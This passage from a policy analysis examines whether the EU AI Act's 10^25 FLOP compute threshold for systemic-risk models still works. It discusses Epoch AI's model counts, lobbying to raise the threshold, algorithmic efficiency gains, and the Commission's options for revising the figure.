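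This proposal relied on the belief that new capabilities come largely from more compute and are therefore fairly predictable. The Centre pointed to a planned supercomputer that might train models with up to 100,000 times GPT-4's compute as early as 2028. If much of the progress comes from better algorithms instead, a unit that mainly monitors compute will miss a good part of it.

### How many models are above the threshold?

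In December 2023, The Future Society knew of two models above 10^25 FLOP, one of them unconfirmed. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. Epoch searched the leading developers' recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It did not count fine-tuned versions separately. When a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated the compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

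The number is certainly higher now. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

A long list is a problem because the Act reserves the systemic-risk class for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Nine of the models on Epoch's list have estimates below 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is slightly less than the estimate for GPT-4. They include Mistral Large and Aramco's Metabrain, both at about 1.1 × 10^25, and neither could plausibly be the most advanced model of 2026. Their providers could contest the classification, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act allows this only where a model "exceptionally"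 does not belong in the class. If dozens of ordinary models cross the threshold, the AI Office will have to handle exceptions routinely.

The burden is smaller than it looks from the number of models, though. The 33 models come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A company can reuse much of its safety procedure across its models, and most of these developers can easily afford it.

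*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August 2025. It names no author, and although it takes the side of companies that develop models and host them on their own platforms, several firms fit that description. Its main argument is that the 10^25 threshold covers less capable models than lawmakers intended.

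The submission also objects to how the Commission planned to count compute. Under the draft guidelines, a company that slightly modified a model just below the threshold could have pushed the total over it and become the provider of a model with systemic risk. Developers might then have avoided small safety improvements to stay below the threshold. The final guidelines largely fixed this problem for companies that modify someone else's model, because only a large modification now makes the company a provider. The Commission did not accept the submission's request to exclude all compute used to generate synthetic data.

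Epoch's figures do not support 10^26 as a replacement. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and only two exceed 10^26: Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the latter at 6.4 × 10^25, would have fallen outside the presumption. The higher threshold would have removed Mistral Large from the class, but also several of the leading models of the time.

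### The same capability from less compute

A fixed threshold can also catch too little, as Google warned in 2023, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If so, the compute needed after *t* years is:

compute needed = original compute / 6^t

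For a capability that originally took 10^25 FLOP, three years of such progress give:

10^25 / 6^3 = 10^25 / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The result depends heavily on the rate. The table compares it with an arbitrary rate half as large.

| Years later | Compute needed at sixfold yearly gain | Compute needed at threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
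| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could match GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOP five months after OpenAI trained it. After three years, the model in the example would fall below 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission would then have to depart from its own test before it could put the model in the systemic-risk class.

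This is an illustration, not a forecast. The sixfold figure is an average, and the gain may be larger or smaller for a particular capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The calculation also assumes that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones, but many help small runs less, as Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his invented example, a design that uses only part of the model for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. The true requirement after three years could therefore be well above 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Distillation lowers the requirement, because the parent model's compute does not count.

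Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models may soon make compute a poor proxy for risk. They doubt that high compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for a model to be risky, and they recommend that the AI Office reconsider the thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the paper, but its authors alone are responsible for its contents.

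Whether any of this makes 10^25 too high depends on what the class is for. If it is for the most advanced current models, as the Act's definition implies, a model that only matches GPT-4 in 2026 does not belong in it, and the threshold should rise as the leading models improve. But if GPT-4's capabilities were dangerous enough to justify the duties in 2023, they did not become harmless once other developers could reproduce them cheaply. Society may have adapted since then, for example with better defences against cyberattacks, but that is not guaranteed. Someone concerned with the absolute level of danger would therefore want the threshold to fall.

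A threshold that rises with the leading models must still be low enough to cover them. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December 2026 (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years had come from better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his conclusion that training compute is no longer enough to indicate what a model can do.

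*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. This makes it more comparable with the Act's total, which covers all training, though Anthropic may still have counted synthetic data differently from the Commission. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the strongest models to have used more than 10^26. He had estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series and has now lowered his guess to roughly a quarter of that. Outsiders' estimates can evidently be far off, and Epoch's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 may be too high as well.

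Kaplan's statement weakens the case for raising the threshold to 10^26, because most of the year's Claude models would then fall outside the presumption. It does not show that 10^25 has already failed, since a model can use well under 10^26 FLOP and still exceed 10^25, and Anthropic has not said that any of its leading models fell below the present threshold. It is less clear how long leading models will stay above it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would need less than 10^25 about 15 months later.

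Reinforcement learning weakens the proxy further. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, although they had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later training stages. Epoch's rough compute estimates for 3.5 and 3.7 are also nearly equal, at 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite its better pretraining result. The scores come from tests with differing settings, so small gaps mean little, but a 12-point gap is harder to explain that way.

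Compute is still useful as an early warning before training, but falling below the threshold is now weaker evidence that a model is not among the most capable. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP therefore matters more than it did in 2024.

The Commission would have to find such a model without a notification from its provider. Incident reports might not help either, because providers of models outside the systemic-risk class have no comparable duty to report serious incidents, as Meyers and colleagues point out. The Commission would probably have to rely on public benchmarks, alerts from the scientific panel and its own monitoring. A foresight unit could do some of that work if it followed algorithms and test results as well as compute. The Centre also suggested that an understaffed AI Office should start with the riskiest models, generally those with the largest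 compute budgets. That was sensible in 2024, but today it could mean that the Office gets to efficient models last.

### Revising the threshold

The Commission can change the figure without reopening the whole law. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024), it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators used for classification. Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting within three months of its adoption, and either can extend that period by another three. A new figure could therefore take half a year to enter into force, even if neither objects.

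The word "shall" obliges the Commission to revise the threshold when necessary, but the Commission has to judge when that is. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could make a change necessary. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it makes large training runs cheaper and so more ordinary models cross it. But better algorithms let developers build capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The article does not specify which reason should take priority.

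Raising the threshold to 10^26 would shorten the list of models, though perhaps not for long. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and says such a threshold could become difficult to operate within a few years. The projection may be too high if other developers rely on algorithms as much as Anthropic does. Fewer models would then cross 10^26, and the threshold would miss more of the leading ones.

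Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, the level at which The Future Society recommended binding requirements in 2023, would catch more of the efficient models. It would also catch many weak models and burden small developers, who find compliance hardest to afford. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress, and the Commission would then face the same decision.

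Capability tests would address the problem more directly. The submission in the German lobby register calls them the best measure and suggests testing six areas: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long inputs, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering. But it proposes them only as an optional alternative to compute, because models quickly reach the top of existing benchmarks and no standard method exists. If providers could choose the measure, they would have little reason to pick a test that put their model in the systemic-risk class, so an optional test would exempt weak models above the threshold without catching strong ones below it.

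Agreement on a compulsory test is not close. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date. A test would also have to measure the right thing, and Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. If so, a benchmark score can replace the compute figure but cannot settle how much uncertainty should trigger the duties.

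Kaplan's proposals for pacing AI development suggest what a broader set of tests might include. Anthropic wants to combine evaluations of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and the share of AI development that AI itself carries out. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss. Like compute, pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that limits on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. The Commission could draw on both proposals if it supplemented the AI Act's indicators, though neither was written for the Act. Dropping the compute presumption altogether would probably need an amendment by Parliament and the Council.

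As of December 2026, the Commission appears not to have changed the threshold. During the consultation on the 2025 guidelines, the AI Office acknowledged that compute was an "imperfect proxy", but the Commission kept it. The lobby submission had asked the Commission to raise the threshold before the rules began to apply, and it did not. By April 2026, experts and national governments had also called for an update, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to one. He described the issue as an early test of how the EU would combine adaptable rules with legal predictability.

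The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the changes that European Parliament Research describes deal with matters such as missing standards, national governance and later deadlines for high-risk systems. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August, and no delegated act is known to have changed it since.
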